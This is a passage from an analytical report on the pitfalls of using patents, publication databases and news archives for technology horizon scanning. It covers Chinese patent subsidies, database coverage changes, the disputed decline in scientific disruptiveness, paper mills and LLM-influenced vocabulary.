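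The 2024 figure amounts to about one in 1,300 new US applications, based on the filing totals that Squires (2026), the head of the US patent office, gave Congress. Secrecy therefore hides almost nothing from a scan of a field such as medical devices. It hides more from a scan of military technology, but nobody outside government can estimate how much, because the list of sensitive subjects is itself secret. The last readable version dates from 1971 and, Nestor reports, included chemical weapons, noise devices for psychological warfare, inflatable boats and solar photovoltaic generators. Analysts at the agencies that request the orders know what they have hidden, but foreign analysts and public bodies such as the Joint Research Centre don't. Other governments also keep patent applications secret, and the United States has agreements on this with at least 15 of them.

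A paper can describe an invention before a secrecy order covers it, because US law lets inventors publish their work up to a year before they apply for a patent. Nestor argues that changes to the law in 2013 widened this exception. The government also lifts secrecy orders, including 40 in 2024, and any patent that follows enters the database years late with its original filing date.

### Filings without much invention

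China's patent office received 1,927,500 applications for invention patents in 2025, up 5.43% on the year before, according to China IP Law Update's *China 2025 Patent Filing Trends*. It received another 2,649,201 for utility models, a quicker and weaker right that the office grants without a full check that the idea is new and inventive. An analyst who includes utility models will count 4.6 million Chinese applications where one who leaves them out will count 1.9 million. (Both figures leave out designs, which cover only a product's appearance.)

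Officials encouraged many of these filings. Shanghai and other richer regions began to subsidise patents in 1999, and 29 of 30 provinces had programmes by 2007. Some paid filing fees, some paid examination fees, and some paid a reward once the office granted the patent. The rewards ranged from 500 yuan in Hebei to 15,000 yuan in Tibet.

Dang and Motohashi measured the effect of the subsidies by matching patents to survey data on large and medium-sized Chinese firms. For a typical firm, the subsidies raised applications by about 23% and granted patents by about 26%. Grants rose more than applications even though examiners should have rejected the weakest of the extra applications. Dang and Motohashi's explanation was that firms wrote narrower claims when they would earn a reward for any granted patent. Claims are the sentences that define what a patent covers, and each added word narrows them.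 A claim to "a battery with a porous zinc electrode coated in carbon" covers fewer batteries than a claim to "a battery with a zinc electrode", but it is easier to get past an examiner. Dang and Motohashi detected the narrower claims by counting the nouns.

An analyst could correct for this by dividing 1,260 granted patents by 1.26 to get 1,000. But the 26% is an average, and the true excess varied between provinces, years and types of firm. Wang (2024), in *How do patent subsidies drive SMEs to patent?*, found that the programmes led even small firms that were not innovating to file. The payments were small, and Wang argues that firms expected patents to bring them other government favours later. However, *Could government lead the way* (2021) found in provincial data from 1995 to 2010 that subsidies improved the quality of patents as well as their number, mostly through firms that already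 had experience of innovation. Even in Dang and Motohashi's data, patent counts rose with research spending and financial results, so the counts still carried information.

China's patent office, CNIPA, has been trying to undo the inflation. Its 2021 *Notice of the China National Intellectual Property Administration on More Strictly Regulating Patent Applications* accused some local governments of blindly pursuing numerical targets. The office ordered an end to subsidies for applications by June 2021 and a phase-out of all other patent subsidies by 2025, according to Xinhua's *China to cancel all patent subsidies* (2021). In 2024 it investigated 597,000 "irregular" applications, about a tenth of all filings, down from 815,000 in 2021, according to National Law Review's *CNIPA Releases Report on the Development of Building a Strong Intellectual Property* (2025). Irregular applications include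 those with made-up data, those for inventions randomly generated by a computer program, and batches of near-identical applications split between different names or addresses to avoid notice.

In January 2026 a deputy director of China's patent office was still calling for the "complete elimination" of local patent subsidies, as National Law Review's *CNIPA January 2026 Press Conference* (2026) reports. By then, nine government departments had told institutions not to use patent counts as the main basis for promotions, project reviews or university assessments. But the government still sets patent targets. It used to count invention patents per 10,000 people and now counts only "high-value" ones. There were 16 of these per 10,000 people at the end of 2025, and the government wants at least 22 within five years, according to China Daily's *Patent push aimed at improving innovation* (2026).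 This target gives local officials a reason to get patents into the high-value category.

The campaign has made recent grant figures hard to interpret. The count for the first half of 2026 comes from *올해 상반기 중국, 총 45만 3천건의 발명특허 등록 승인* (2026), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CRI, and the earlier counts are derived from figures in SLW and National Law Review.

| Period | Invention patents granted in China |
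|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | 553,649 |
| First half of 2025 | 394,462 |
| Second half of 2025 | about 577,500 |
| First half of 2026 | 453,000 |

Grants fell by 29% from one year to the next and then rose by 46% in six months, while applications in 2025 grew by about 5%. Chinese inventors' work can't have changed that much that fast. SLW suggests the end of subsidies, the crackdown and the new target as possible reasons for the fall, but the patent office gave no reason.

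A subsidy that raises patent counts by 25% in every field exaggerates China's share of world patents but leaves the ranking of technologies within China unchanged. If officials favour particular fields, those fields will also move up that ranking. Guan (2025), in *Coordinated Patents*, argues that state direction of Chinese patenting has weakened market signals and produced patent thickets, which are dense groups of overlapping patents around one product.

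Companies build patent thickets without state direction. In the 1994 survey, firms said they patented partly to stop rivals from patenting something similar, to have something to trade in negotiations, and to avoid lawsuits. Chemical firms often patented substitutes for their own products so that nobody else could sell them. Such a firm might file 60 applications on variants of a coating it never means to make. A word count would show a burst of activity, which an analyst could easily mistake for 60 separate advances. Checking how many organisations are filing helps, just as Porter and colleagues require more than one author before they score a term.

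### Counting inventions instead of applications

One remedy for inflated counts is to count families, and another is to count only families with filings in more than one country. Foreign filing costs money, and local subsidies and targets do less to encourage it. The two steps can have opposite effects. Suppose inventors in country A make 1,000 inventions and file 50 of them in three other countries as well, while inventors in country B make 300 and file 120 of them in three other countries:

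| | Country A | Country B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applications | 1,150 | 660 | A, by 1.7 to 1 |
| Families | 1,000 | 300 | A, by 3.3 to 1 |
| Families filed in more than one country | 50 | 120 | B, by 2.4 to 1 |

Counting families removes B's duplicates and makes A look stronger. Requiring a foreign filing then reverses the ranking.

China's real figures change in a similar way, but China still ranks first. International applications under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which let an applicant seek protection in many countries through one filing, roughly approximate the number of patent families filed abroad. The table combines WIPO's office counts with the treaty figures in WIPO's *International patent applications by origin (PCT System)*, and takes China's office total from China IP Law Update.

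| 2024 | Applications at the national office | International applications by residents |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1,828,054 | 69,991 |
| United States | 603,194 | 54,227 |
| Japan | 306,855 | 48,407 |
| South Korea | 246,245 | 23,842 |

China leads the United States by three to one in the first column and by 1.3 to one in the second. The columns aren't strictly comparable, because national offices also receive applications from foreigners, but these make up about 9% of China's total, which is too little to explain the gap between the two ratios. In 2025 China's international filings rose to 73,718 and those from the United States fell to 52,617.

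Eulaerts and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre report that China and the United States lead patenting in all twelve clusters of weak signals on the 2024 list, and that European organisations file fewer patents even where they lead in research. China's leading position would be more convincing if it held when counting only inventions that applicants had also filed abroad. Hudson Institute's *Does China Really Dominate Global Innovation?* argues, more generally, that high rates of subsidised filing do not demonstrate leadership.

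Filtering by foreign filings is also imperfect. A Chinese company with hundreds of millions of customers at home may have no reason to pay for protection in France. International counts are also slower, because an applicant has 12 months to file abroad, and one using the Patent Cooperation Treaty usually has 30 months from the first filing to decide which countries to enter. A patent family that looks domestic when it first appears may later include foreign filings.

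### Wording, codes and citations

A search can miss even a published patent on a serious invention, because attorneys who want broad protection replace specific words with general ones. A spring becomes a "resilient member", so that a rival who uses rubber instead of a steel spring still infringes. A stretchable touch sensor might become a "deformable layer responsive to an applied load", which a search for "touch sensor" may miss.

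*Tracing the Flow of Knowledge From Science to Technology Using Deep Learning* (Rose, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) offers a measure of how far patent language differs from scientific language. The team, most of it at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich, trained an embedding model on both patents and papers. They tested it on 327,666 pairs of a US patent and a paper that shared at least one author and were identified as describing the same invention. For each patent, the model ranked papers published within nine years on either side by similarity. The matching paper was among the top 1,000 about three-quarters of the time. Some of the misses probably reflect wrongly matched pairs, since misses were less common among the pairs the team was surest of, but even there one paper in ten fell outside the top 1,000.

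Classification codes avoid the problem of wording, because examiners assign them by what an invention does. But patent offices revise the codes as technology changes, and then apply new codes to old patents. The international system added a code for quantum computing, G06N 10/00, only in 2019. An analyst can now use it to find quantum computing patents from the early 2000s in a single search, but in 2005 would have had to guess at keywords and look through several broader classes.

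Reclassifying old patents is another form of hindsight leakage. Suppose someone tests a scanning method on today's database after deleting everything filed after 2010. The remaining patents still carry codes that examiners devised because the technology later became important. The method will appear to work because it finds a well-labelled grouping that no one could have seen in 2010. The same problem can affect methods that look for codes appearing together for the first time, as Fenoaltea and colleagues' does, because a reclassified patent may show a combination years before any examiner recorded it. A fair test needs an edition of the database released at the time, which organisations that keep their old copies of PATSTAT have.

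Patent citations depend on national law. In the United States, applicants must disclose every relevant document they know of, and a court can make the patent unenforceable if they don't, so they tend to list everything. At the European Patent Office, examiners add the references to other patents and label each by its relevance to the application. The Chinese records that Dang and Motohashi used contained no citations, so they could not judge Chinese patents by citation counts. A scan that follows citations will find American patents far better connected than others, partly because American applicants risk more by omitting a document.

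Rose and colleagues tested whether the American duty also makes citations less relevant. They collected 15.9 million links between patents filed from 1970 to 2024 and the scientific papers they cite, then checked whether each cited paper was among the 1,000 papers most similar to the patent, out of everything published up to the year of filing. Only 13% were. This is a strict test, since a paper can supply a useful method while being about something else, but the share is far below the three-quarters for patents and papers on the same invention.

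They then compared patent offices, adjusting for technical field, filing year and the number of papers each patent cites. Each figure is the difference, in percentage points, between an office and the European Patent Office in the chance that a cited paper is among the 1,000 most similar.

| Patent office | Difference |
|---|---|
| China | +9 |
| South Korea | +4 |
| Japan | −2 |
| Israel | −3 |
| Canada | −6 |
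| United States | −7 |

Rose and colleagues predicted that the United States and Israel would score low because both have a duty of disclosure. They conclude that the results confirm this, but the support is mixed. Israel's gap shrank from 12 points to 3 after the adjustments, and Canada, which they had not identified as having such a duty, scored lower than Israel. The American result is solid, and the duty is a plausible cause, but something else must be lowering the Canadian figure.

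An analyst who counts citations to science will therefore overrate how closely American patents depend on research. The same caution applies to studies, such as Tao and colleagues' test of language models, that treat a patent's citation of a paper as proof that the paper was useful. The cited papers can also be old. In a set of European patents that Rose and colleagues examined, half of the cited papers had come out at least eight years before the patent.

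## Where do publication databases mislead?

Scientific papers usually become public sooner than patents, but analysts find them through databases that each hold only some of them. A database's owners decide which journals, languages and kinds of document to include, and they revise those choices over time. A topic can therefore seem to appear, grow or vanish because the database's coverage changed.

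### What each database includes

The Joint Research Centre's lists rely on Scopus, a database owned by the publisher Elsevier. *Scopus data crosses the 100 million item threshold!* (Feldner, 2025) reports that it holds 28,791 journals, 12.9 million conference papers and 2.64 million preprints. A board of 17 specialists decides which journals to admit. Web of Science, from the data company Clarivate, is also selective and has more than 22,000 journals in its main collection. OpenAlex is free and gathers records from publishers, repositories and other databases without selecting journals.

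| | Scopus | Web of Science | OpenAlex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 100 million | 101 million | 477 million |
| Share of 62,701 open-access titles it indexes | 12% | 10% | 55% |
| Document types it distinguishes | 18 | 87 | 16 |

The second row uses figures from *Geographical and Disciplinary Coverage of Open Access Journals* (2024), which checked the databases against a worldwide directory of open-access publications. Scopus and Web of Science favour journals from Europe, North America and Oceania. OpenAlex is more balanced, and *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (2025) notes that it has more African publications than the other two. But OpenAlex under-represents Africa as much as Web of Science does, relative to the number of journals the continent publishes.

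Much of OpenAlex's larger total isn't papers. OpenAlex (2026) reported adding 192 million works, including datasets and software, when it rebuilt its database in an update called Walden. Haupka (2026), in *Walden*, found that journals supplied 61% of the records for 2018 to 2024 before the change and 35% after. About 6.4 million of the new records came from a catalogue of physical samples, such as rocks. With only 16 document types (last row of the table, from *Analysis of the Publication and Document Types in OpenAlex, Web of Science*, 2024), an analyst has a harder time removing what isn't research.

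English dominates all of these databases. *Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies* (2025) compared the language labels of articles that appear in both OpenAlex and Web of Science. Chinese was the fifth most common language by Web of Science's labels, but OpenAlex labelled only 394 of the articles as Chinese. OpenAlex probably guesses the language from the title and abstract, which Chinese journals often translate into English. Both databases also lack most work that appears only in Chinese-language journals, so a scan of either can miss a technology that Chinese engineers write about only in Chinese. Sorbonne University, which ended its contract with Web of Science, complained of similar gaps in French-language work, the humanities and anything other than journal articles.

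### Why computing is the hardest case

In most sciences, journal articles are the main record of results, but computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences that review full papers, and many never write a journal version. The transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models, appeared in 2017 as a preprint and a conference paper. A scan limited to journals would have missed it until journal authors began to use it.

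Scopus indexes conference papers, but the databases don't label them consistently. Haupka found that after the Walden update, the number of 2018–2024 records that OpenAlex attributes to conferences fell from 1.33 million to 0.77 million. OpenAlex may have relabelled many of the missing records, but an analyst who searches only conference records would still find 42% fewer for those years.

Comparisons based on journals can hide this problem. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026) found that in computer science, OpenAlex counted only 2.4% fewer papers from 90 German institutions than Scopus did. But the comparison covered top-tier journals, which both databases index thoroughly, so it is weak evidence about how well they cover conferences.

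Preprint servers release papers within days, which makes them the fastest source for computing. But they cover fields unevenly. The largest, arXiv, covers mainly physics, mathematics and computing, while bioRxiv covers biology, and engineers in many older industries rarely post preprints. Servers also do little to check quality. Scopus began including preprints only in 2021 and takes them from only seven servers.

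A scan that includes preprints can also count the same work twice. Suppose researchers post 500 preprints on a topic in 2024 and publish all of them at conferences in 2025. Software that fails to match the versions, perhaps because the titles changed, will count 1,000 papers, and the topic will seem to have stayed active a year longer than it did.

### When the database grows instead of the topic

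The latest year in a publication database is always incomplete, because publishers send some records late and the database takes time to process them. In the earlier example, a half-indexed year cut a term's emergence score by a third. Between September 2025 and February 2026, the number of 2024 journal articles in OpenAlex rose by 3.2%, according to Haupka, while the totals for 2018 to 2021 changed by less than 0.3%. Some of the extra articles came from new sources that OpenAlex added in the rebuild, and others had probably arrived late. Changes in the database alone raised the apparent growth in articles between 2023 and 2024 from 6.7% to 8.3%.

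Truncation is worse when it affects some topics more than others. Suppose an analyst scans early in 2026, when the database has 95% of the journal articles from 2025 but only 60% of the conference papers. If a computing topic grew from 800 conference papers to 1,000, the database will show 600, so the topic will appear to have shrunk by a quarter when it grew by a quarter. For a topic of the same size in chemistry, where researchers publish in journals, the database will show 950.

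Databases also grow by adding journals. Scopus' *Content Coverage Guide* (2014) lists about 20,800 peer-reviewed journals. By 2025, that number had risen by 38% and the number of conference papers had doubled. If the new journals resemble the old ones, a topic's paper count will rise with the database even if interest in the topic is flat. Dividing by the total number of papers corrects for this, so a topic's share of papers is a safer measure than its count.

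Shares fail when the new journals differ from the old ones. In this invented example, a database adds engineering journals between one year and the next, and 1% of engineering papers in both years concern a certain coating:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers in the database | 1,000,000 | 1,100,000 | +10% |
| Engineering papers | 200,000 | 300,000 | +50% |
| Papers on the coating | 2,000 | 3,000 | +50% |
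| Coating's share of all papers | 0.20% | 0.27% | +36% |
| Coating's share of engineering papers | 1% | 1% | 0% |

The mix of journals changes over time. In the 2026 edition of Clarivate's journal rankings, which covers 22,643 journals, the number of journals published in China and India grew fastest, according to KTU Library's *Clarivate Analytics Journal Metrics for 2025 and a Webinar* (2026). Subjects popular with researchers there will gain share in a scan that uses those journals, even if interest in them has not grown.

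An analyst can calculate shares within each field, or count only journals that the database covered in every year. The second method entirely removes the effect of new journals, but it also excludes those that researchers start when a field is young, which horizon scanners most want to see.

A similar problem arises when a new edition of a database changes the kinds of record it includes. The Walden update raised the number of OpenAlex records for 2018 to 2024 from 60 million to 107 million. The share of a topic with the same 10,000 papers in both editions would have fallen from 1.7 to 0.9 papers per 10,000 records. Dividing by journal articles alone avoids this, since their number rose by only 1%.

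A single journal can cause a jump in a term's use. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) searched biomedical abstracts for such jumps. It found one in 2016 for "mitogenome", the DNA of a cell's mitochondria, but the word came mostly from the journal *Mitochondrial DNA*. The researchers left it out of their main results. Counting how many journals use a term is an easy way to catch such cases.

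### Missing references and the decline of disruption

Gaps in the data may have produced one of the best-known recent findings about science. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and reported in *Nature* that both had become much less disruptive, meaning less likely to break with earlier work. Curry and Waltman (2026), in *Disruption eruption*, summarise the result as a drop of around 90% in average disruptiveness between 1945 and 2010.

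The measure, called the CD index, depends on what later papers cite in the five years after a paper comes out:

CD = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references. B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite only the references. A score of 1 means that none of the papers that cite it also cite its references, and −1 means that all of them do.

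Suppose 20 later papers cite only the paper being scored (F), 30 cite both it and its references (B), and 50 cite only its references (R). The score is (20 − 30) ÷ 100, or −0.1, which is ordinary. If the database has lost the paper's reference list, the software can't identify which later papers cite those references. F becomes 50, B and R become 0, and the score becomes 1, the highest possible.

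*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) identifies 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a disruptiveness score of exactly 1 in the original data. A bug in the plotting software had left them out of the published charts, though they remained in the calculations. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline in disruptiveness almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents. They argue that the original curves reflect improvements in how databases record references, because older records more often lack them.

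The arithmetic supports their concern. Papers with a score of 1 were only 4.3% of the total, but they alone add 0.043 to the average score, which Park's team puts at 0.040. The average therefore depends almost entirely on how many papers have the maximum score, and the argument is about whether those papers belong there.

Holst and colleagues opened 100 randomly chosen papers and 100 patents that the databases listed with no references and a score of 1. They found references in 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents. But they had no access to the Web of Science records that the original team used, so they drew the papers from SciSciNet, a free alternative.

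Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that SciSciNet is much worse than Web of Science at recording references. Of the 48 sampled papers that were also in Web of Science, 45 had their references recorded there. They also found that 20% of the critics' sample was not research. It included at least 2.8 million editorials, obituaries and similar items, as well as some Dr. Seuss books. Nonresearch items fell from 40% of the sample in 1945 to 8% in 2010. Since they rarely cite anything, this decline alone would make records without references less common over time. Some research papers also cite nothing, such as the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on what is now called quantum entanglement.

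Park and colleagues then removed every record without references from the critics' data, and disruptiveness still dropped by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also applied the critics' statistical model, which adjusts for missing references, to the original Web of Science papers. Scores fell by 0.082, close to the difference in score between an average paper and a Nobel winner's. Holst and colleagues had concluded from similar results that the decline disappeared, because the curve looked nearly flat. The comparison with Nobel winners is a better argument than statistical significance, since even a tiny decline would be significant with 22 million papers. But the comparison also shows that scores cluster closely near zero.

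*Nature* published the critique and the reply on 12 August 2026, almost three years after the critics submitted theirs. The critique was now titled "Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption", a weaker claim than the 2024 version made. In a press release, the critics' university, VUB, still describes almost the entire decline as disappearing.

Other researchers have found different faults in the index. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, showed that it falls as the literature grows and reference lists lengthen, even if the research itself does not change. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) re-examined a test that had seemed to validate the index. In that test, review papers scored lower than the papers they cite, but they scored slightly higher once the 2.5%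 of cited papers with no references were removed. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, reject the index altogether because it oversimplifies citation.

On the other side, *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline in disruptiveness. Some use no citations, including one that analysed the wording of US patents. Park, Leahey and Funk helped compile the list, and many of the studies use the same index on overlapping databases, so the list provides less independent evidence than 105 separate studies would. The exceptions include AI research, where one study found disruption rising after 2014.

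*Meta Morsels 3* (Curry, October 2026) described the dispute as not fully resolved, with signs of a compromise. Missing references clearly inflated the original estimate of a decline of around 90%, but a smaller decline may well be real.

Citation-based scans have the same weakness. A new paper whose references are missing can't be clustered by what it cites, and novelty measures may score it as a break with the past. Improvements to the data also change the results. After the Walden update, OpenAlex recorded 15% more references for articles from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a major publisher in electronics and computing. An analyst who reclustered those fields by citation might find new clusters that came from the extra references.

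Outsiders could have settled more of the dispute if the original records had been open, as Curry and Waltman argue. CWTS (2026), the Leiden University research centre that produces a well-known university ranking, has decided to stop using Web of Science, partly because others can't reproduce studies based on it. But open data also change. OpenAlex corrected 44 million records in a single update in 2026, according to *Data update (repository source attribution fix)* (2026). As with PATSTAT, repeating an old scan requires a saved copy of the edition it used.

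### Fabricated papers

Paper mills are businesses that produce low-quality or invented papers and sell authorship of them. Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, estimated that the number of suspected paper-mill products doubles every 1.5 years, while the literature as a whole doubles every 15. At *PLOS ONE*, 0.25% of editors had handled 30% of the retracted articles. Part of the measured growth may come from better detection, since investigators now check more often for duplicated images and other signs of fraud. Even so, according to Retraction Watch's *Fighting coordinated publication fraud is like 'emptying an overflowing bathtub'* (2025), fraudulent papers have multiplied faster than journals can retract them.

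Fabricated papers produce growth figures much like those of an emerging technology. If their output doubles every 1.5 years, it quadruples in three, so three-quarters of all the papers ever produced date from the last three years. A topic made up entirely of such papers would have an activeness of 75%, compared with about 20% for a topic that grows at the same rate as science overall. The papers would probably also pass a test of semantic compactness, because paper mills reuse templates, which makes the papers similar.

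There is less evidence on which subjects attract mass-produced papers than on how quickly such papers are multiplying. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026) describes three years of explosive growth in papers that analyse open health datasets, many of them with misleading or biologically implausible findings. These datasets let an author pair any exposure with any disease, so one template covering 50 exposures and 40 diseases yields 2,000 possible papers. Not all of these papers come from paper mills, and some authors may just be careless. Mills can place papers more easily on a fashionable subject, because editors expect many submissions on it and one more doesn't stand out. A scanner who finds a fast-growing biomedical topic should therefore check whether independent laboratories are producing the papers before treating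 the growth as real.

### Words that signal no technology

Language models have also changed how honest researchers write. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, studied 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers from 2017 to 2025. They used a list of 379 words that had become unusually common after ChatGPT's release. The words, such as "delves" and "potential", don't name subjects, methods or devices.

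For each word, the team drew a trend line through its use from 2018 to 2022 and extended it to 2025. In December 2025, 33% of abstracts should have contained the word "these", but 50% did. If every abstract that a language model had edited contained it, the edited share would be:

(0.50 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33) = 25%

Many edited abstracts don't contain "these", so 25% is a minimum. The team got closer to the true share by searching for any of a large set of words at once, and estimated that language models had helped to write or edit 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers by the end of 2025. The method was accurate to within two percentage points in simulations where the true share was known. Its main weakness is the trend line, because people may have picked up the style themselves or begun to avoid it. But the estimate fits surveys, including one in mid-2025 in which more than 70% of researchers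 reported using language models for writing.

These words can pass tests designed to detect technologies. "Delves" could easily meet the thresholds that Porter and colleagues set for candidate terms. The Joint Research Centre's compactness filter would probably reject it, since papers that "delve" have little else in common. But the filter wouldn't help in a scan of a single field, where all the papers are alike. Analysts can delete the 379 words, but the list reflects the models of 2024, and later models may overuse different words.

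The change is also uneven between countries. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that language models had helped with 85% of papers from South Korea in 2025 and 28% of those from the UK. Words that had been more common in papers from English-speaking countries became about as common elsewhere. A map of where those words appeared would seem to show an idea spreading from Britain to Asia, when only the writing style had spread.

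### Research that companies keep private

Publication databases also miss research that companies never publish, and AI laboratories have become more secretive as their products have become more valuable. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, relying on unnamed sources, reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review of papers and put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces part of the report, in which a current researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers today. Staff also described the company holding back results that made its own models look weak, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Fortune (2026) reported that the stricter rules coincided with DeepMind losing more researchers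 to rivals, and that analysts at the data firm Zeki thought the rules might have made the laboratory less attractive.

A six-month embargo on a paper delays a signal by less than the 18 months it usually takes for a patent application to be published. Papers that a company never releases are a bigger problem, because they can reverse the meaning of a trend. If a company's laboratory goes from publishing 40 papers a year on a technique to 10, a scan will show interest fading, but the company may be publishing less because the technique has started to make money.

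There is some evidence that this happens to individuals. Jurowetzki and colleagues followed 143,000 AI researchers and found that those who moved to companies later published work that was less cited and less novel. They may have become less original, or their employers may have kept their best work private. An analyst could still learn something by tracking who has moved where, since companies can hide results more easily than hires.

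### Papers that nobody notices for decades

A scan that relies on citations can also miss a correctly indexed paper because hardly anyone cites it. Bibliometric researchers call a paper a "sleeping beauty" if it goes almost unnoticed for a long time and then suddenly attracts many citations. For example, few physicists cited Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's paper before research on quantum information took off.

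*Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015) introduced a measure of how strongly a paper fits this description. It draws a straight line from the number of citations in the year of publication, c₀, to the number in the peak year, c_m, which comes *m* years later. For each year *t*, it measures how far the actual number, c_t, falls below the line:

beauty = sum over all years up to the peak of [c₀ + (c_m − c₀) × t ÷ m − c_t] ÷ max(1, c_t)

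Suppose a paper gets no citations from year 0 to year 9 and then 20 in year 10. The line rises by two a year, so the yearly shortfalls are 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18, which add up to a score of 90. A paper whose citations rise by two a year scores 0.

The formula needs the peak year, so it can identify a sleeping beauty only after the paper has woken. Models that predict citations don't help either, because they rely on the usually sound assumption that a paper with no early citations will never attract many. According to *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015), a paper's chance of waking falls quickly the longer it has been in a deep sleep. A ministry that tried to monitor every neglected paper would have millions to read, and almost none of them would wake.

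These cases still matter for technology. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) notes that more than half of the sleeping beauties in physics, chemistry, engineering and computer science concerned applications. Patents cite some of them, and the wait before the first patent citation had been getting shorter. A scan of only recent papers would miss the original work, but one that watches for old papers with a sudden rise in citations, as Breitzman and Thomas did with patents, could detect when somebody finds a use for it.

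## What does news add, and does combining sources help?

News often covers what papers and patents don't record, such as whether anyone bought a product, how much investors put into the company, or whether a device hurt somebody. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber suspended its road tests, and in 2020 it sold its self-driving unit. Patent applications that Uber had filed before the crash could keep appearing until the autumn of 2019, so a count of its patents would not have reflected the setback for about 18 months.

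News also covers regulators' decisions. In December 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first medicine based on CRISPR gene editing, 11 years after the paper that made the technique famous. A scan of papers would have found CRISPR long before that, but a health ministry couldn't have learned from it that hospitals would soon have to pay for the treatment. News is also fast. *Media Cloud 2.0* (Bermejo, Bhargava and colleagues, 2026) reports that Media Cloud, a free archive for researchers, makes most stories searchable about a day after publication.

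### What a count of articles measures

The number of articles on a technology measures how much attention it is getting, which can have little to do with how widely people use it. Griol-Barres and colleagues give the example of Hennes & Mauritz, a Swedish clothing chain that sold old clothes at the price of new ones under the label "vintage". Newspapers covered the scheme widely because of its marketing, so software that counted articles would have detected a retail trend, although only 1% of the chain's shops took part.

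Much of what newspapers print comes from companies' press offices or from news agencies such as Reuters, which sell the same story to many outlets. Justin Lewis, Andrew Williams and Bob Franklin of Cardiff University studied 2,207 domestic news articles in British national newspapers. They reported in 2008 that 60% came wholly or mainly from agency copy or public relations material.

The visibility and diffusion measures that Yoon designed for web news count each reprint of a story as another document, so they don't separate repeated reporting from independent reporting. Suppose an agency reports a start-up's claim to have built a battery that charges in a minute, and 200 websites reprint the story. In the same week, 15 journalists separately report that factories have begun to use a new coating. The battery would have about 13 times as many articles, but they would all come from one piece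 of reporting.

Deleting identical copies misses reprints that editors have shortened or given new headlines. Grouping similar articles and counting the groups works better. *Global News Synchrony and Diversity During the Start of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) describes a system that did this for 60 million articles from 124 countries, published in the first half of 2020, and found 4,357 news events. Even with grouping, a technology's share of coverage could have fallen in 2020 just because the pandemic took up so much of the limited space for news.

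### Errors in the news databases

Commercial news archives such as Factiva and LexisNexis go back decades, but full-text access is expensive. In *Free Access to World News*, Fronzetti Colladon and Vestrelli (2025) note that few free alternatives exist. They offer software that rebuilds whole articles from short sequences of words in the free files of GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language and Tone. GDELT monitors news in more than 100 languages, and its software tries to identify the events each article describes, with their places and dates.

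Hoffmann, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Lifting the Veil on the Use of Big Data News Repositories*, checked how well this works for protests. They extracted 379,747 protest events from GDELT for six European countries from 2015 to 2020, with about 1.36 million links to news stories. Four coders then read the stories behind a random sample of 1,000 events and could confirm only 448. Some stories didn't mention a protest, and in other cases GDELT's software had assigned the protest to the wrong country. For example, it had recorded many Hong Kong protests as taking place in the United Kingdom.

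Event databases can also count old events as new. Journalists usually put background, such as the number of people killed in a war over previous months, in the later paragraphs. Beieler (2013) suspected that these sentences caused some of the spikes in GDELT's counts. An analyst can keep only events from the first paragraph, but will then lose some real ones that appear only further down.

Events can be false even when many articles mention them. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a classifier to reject false events, then kept only those mentioned in at least 11 articles. Human coders confirmed 3,564 of the remaining 6,190, or 58%.

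GDELT's event categories come from research on conflict, so a technology scan would more likely count words in the articles and avoid these classification errors. It would still include the duplicates and depend on a list of outlets that changes in ways users can't see. *The Economist* reported in 2020, based on a think tank's analysis of GDELT, that protests had become more frequent. That may be true, but adding outlets to the database could produce the same trend.

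Changes in Media Cloud's coverage are better documented. Its archive holds more than 1.8 billion stories, and Bermejo and colleagues trace jumps in volume to 2013 and 2017, when the project added large lists of outlets. Volume has fallen since 2022, but they aren't sure why. More websites may be blocking automated collection because AI companies use it to gather training data, or fewer may be offering the feeds through which Media Cloud finds stories. Judged by raw counts, many technologies would seem to have lost public interest in 2022. Media Cloud also shows each topic's share of all stories, which corrects for changes in total volume but not in the mix of outlets, just as a topic's share of a publication database doesn't correct for changes in the mix of journals.

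English accounts for 44.4% of the stories in Media Cloud, Spanish for 14.5% and Chinese for 3.2%. Its outlets are concentrated in the United States, where the project is based, and the system doesn't properly support searches in languages with logographic writing, such as Chinese. A product launch in California will therefore show up far more in its data than an equally important one in Shenzhen.

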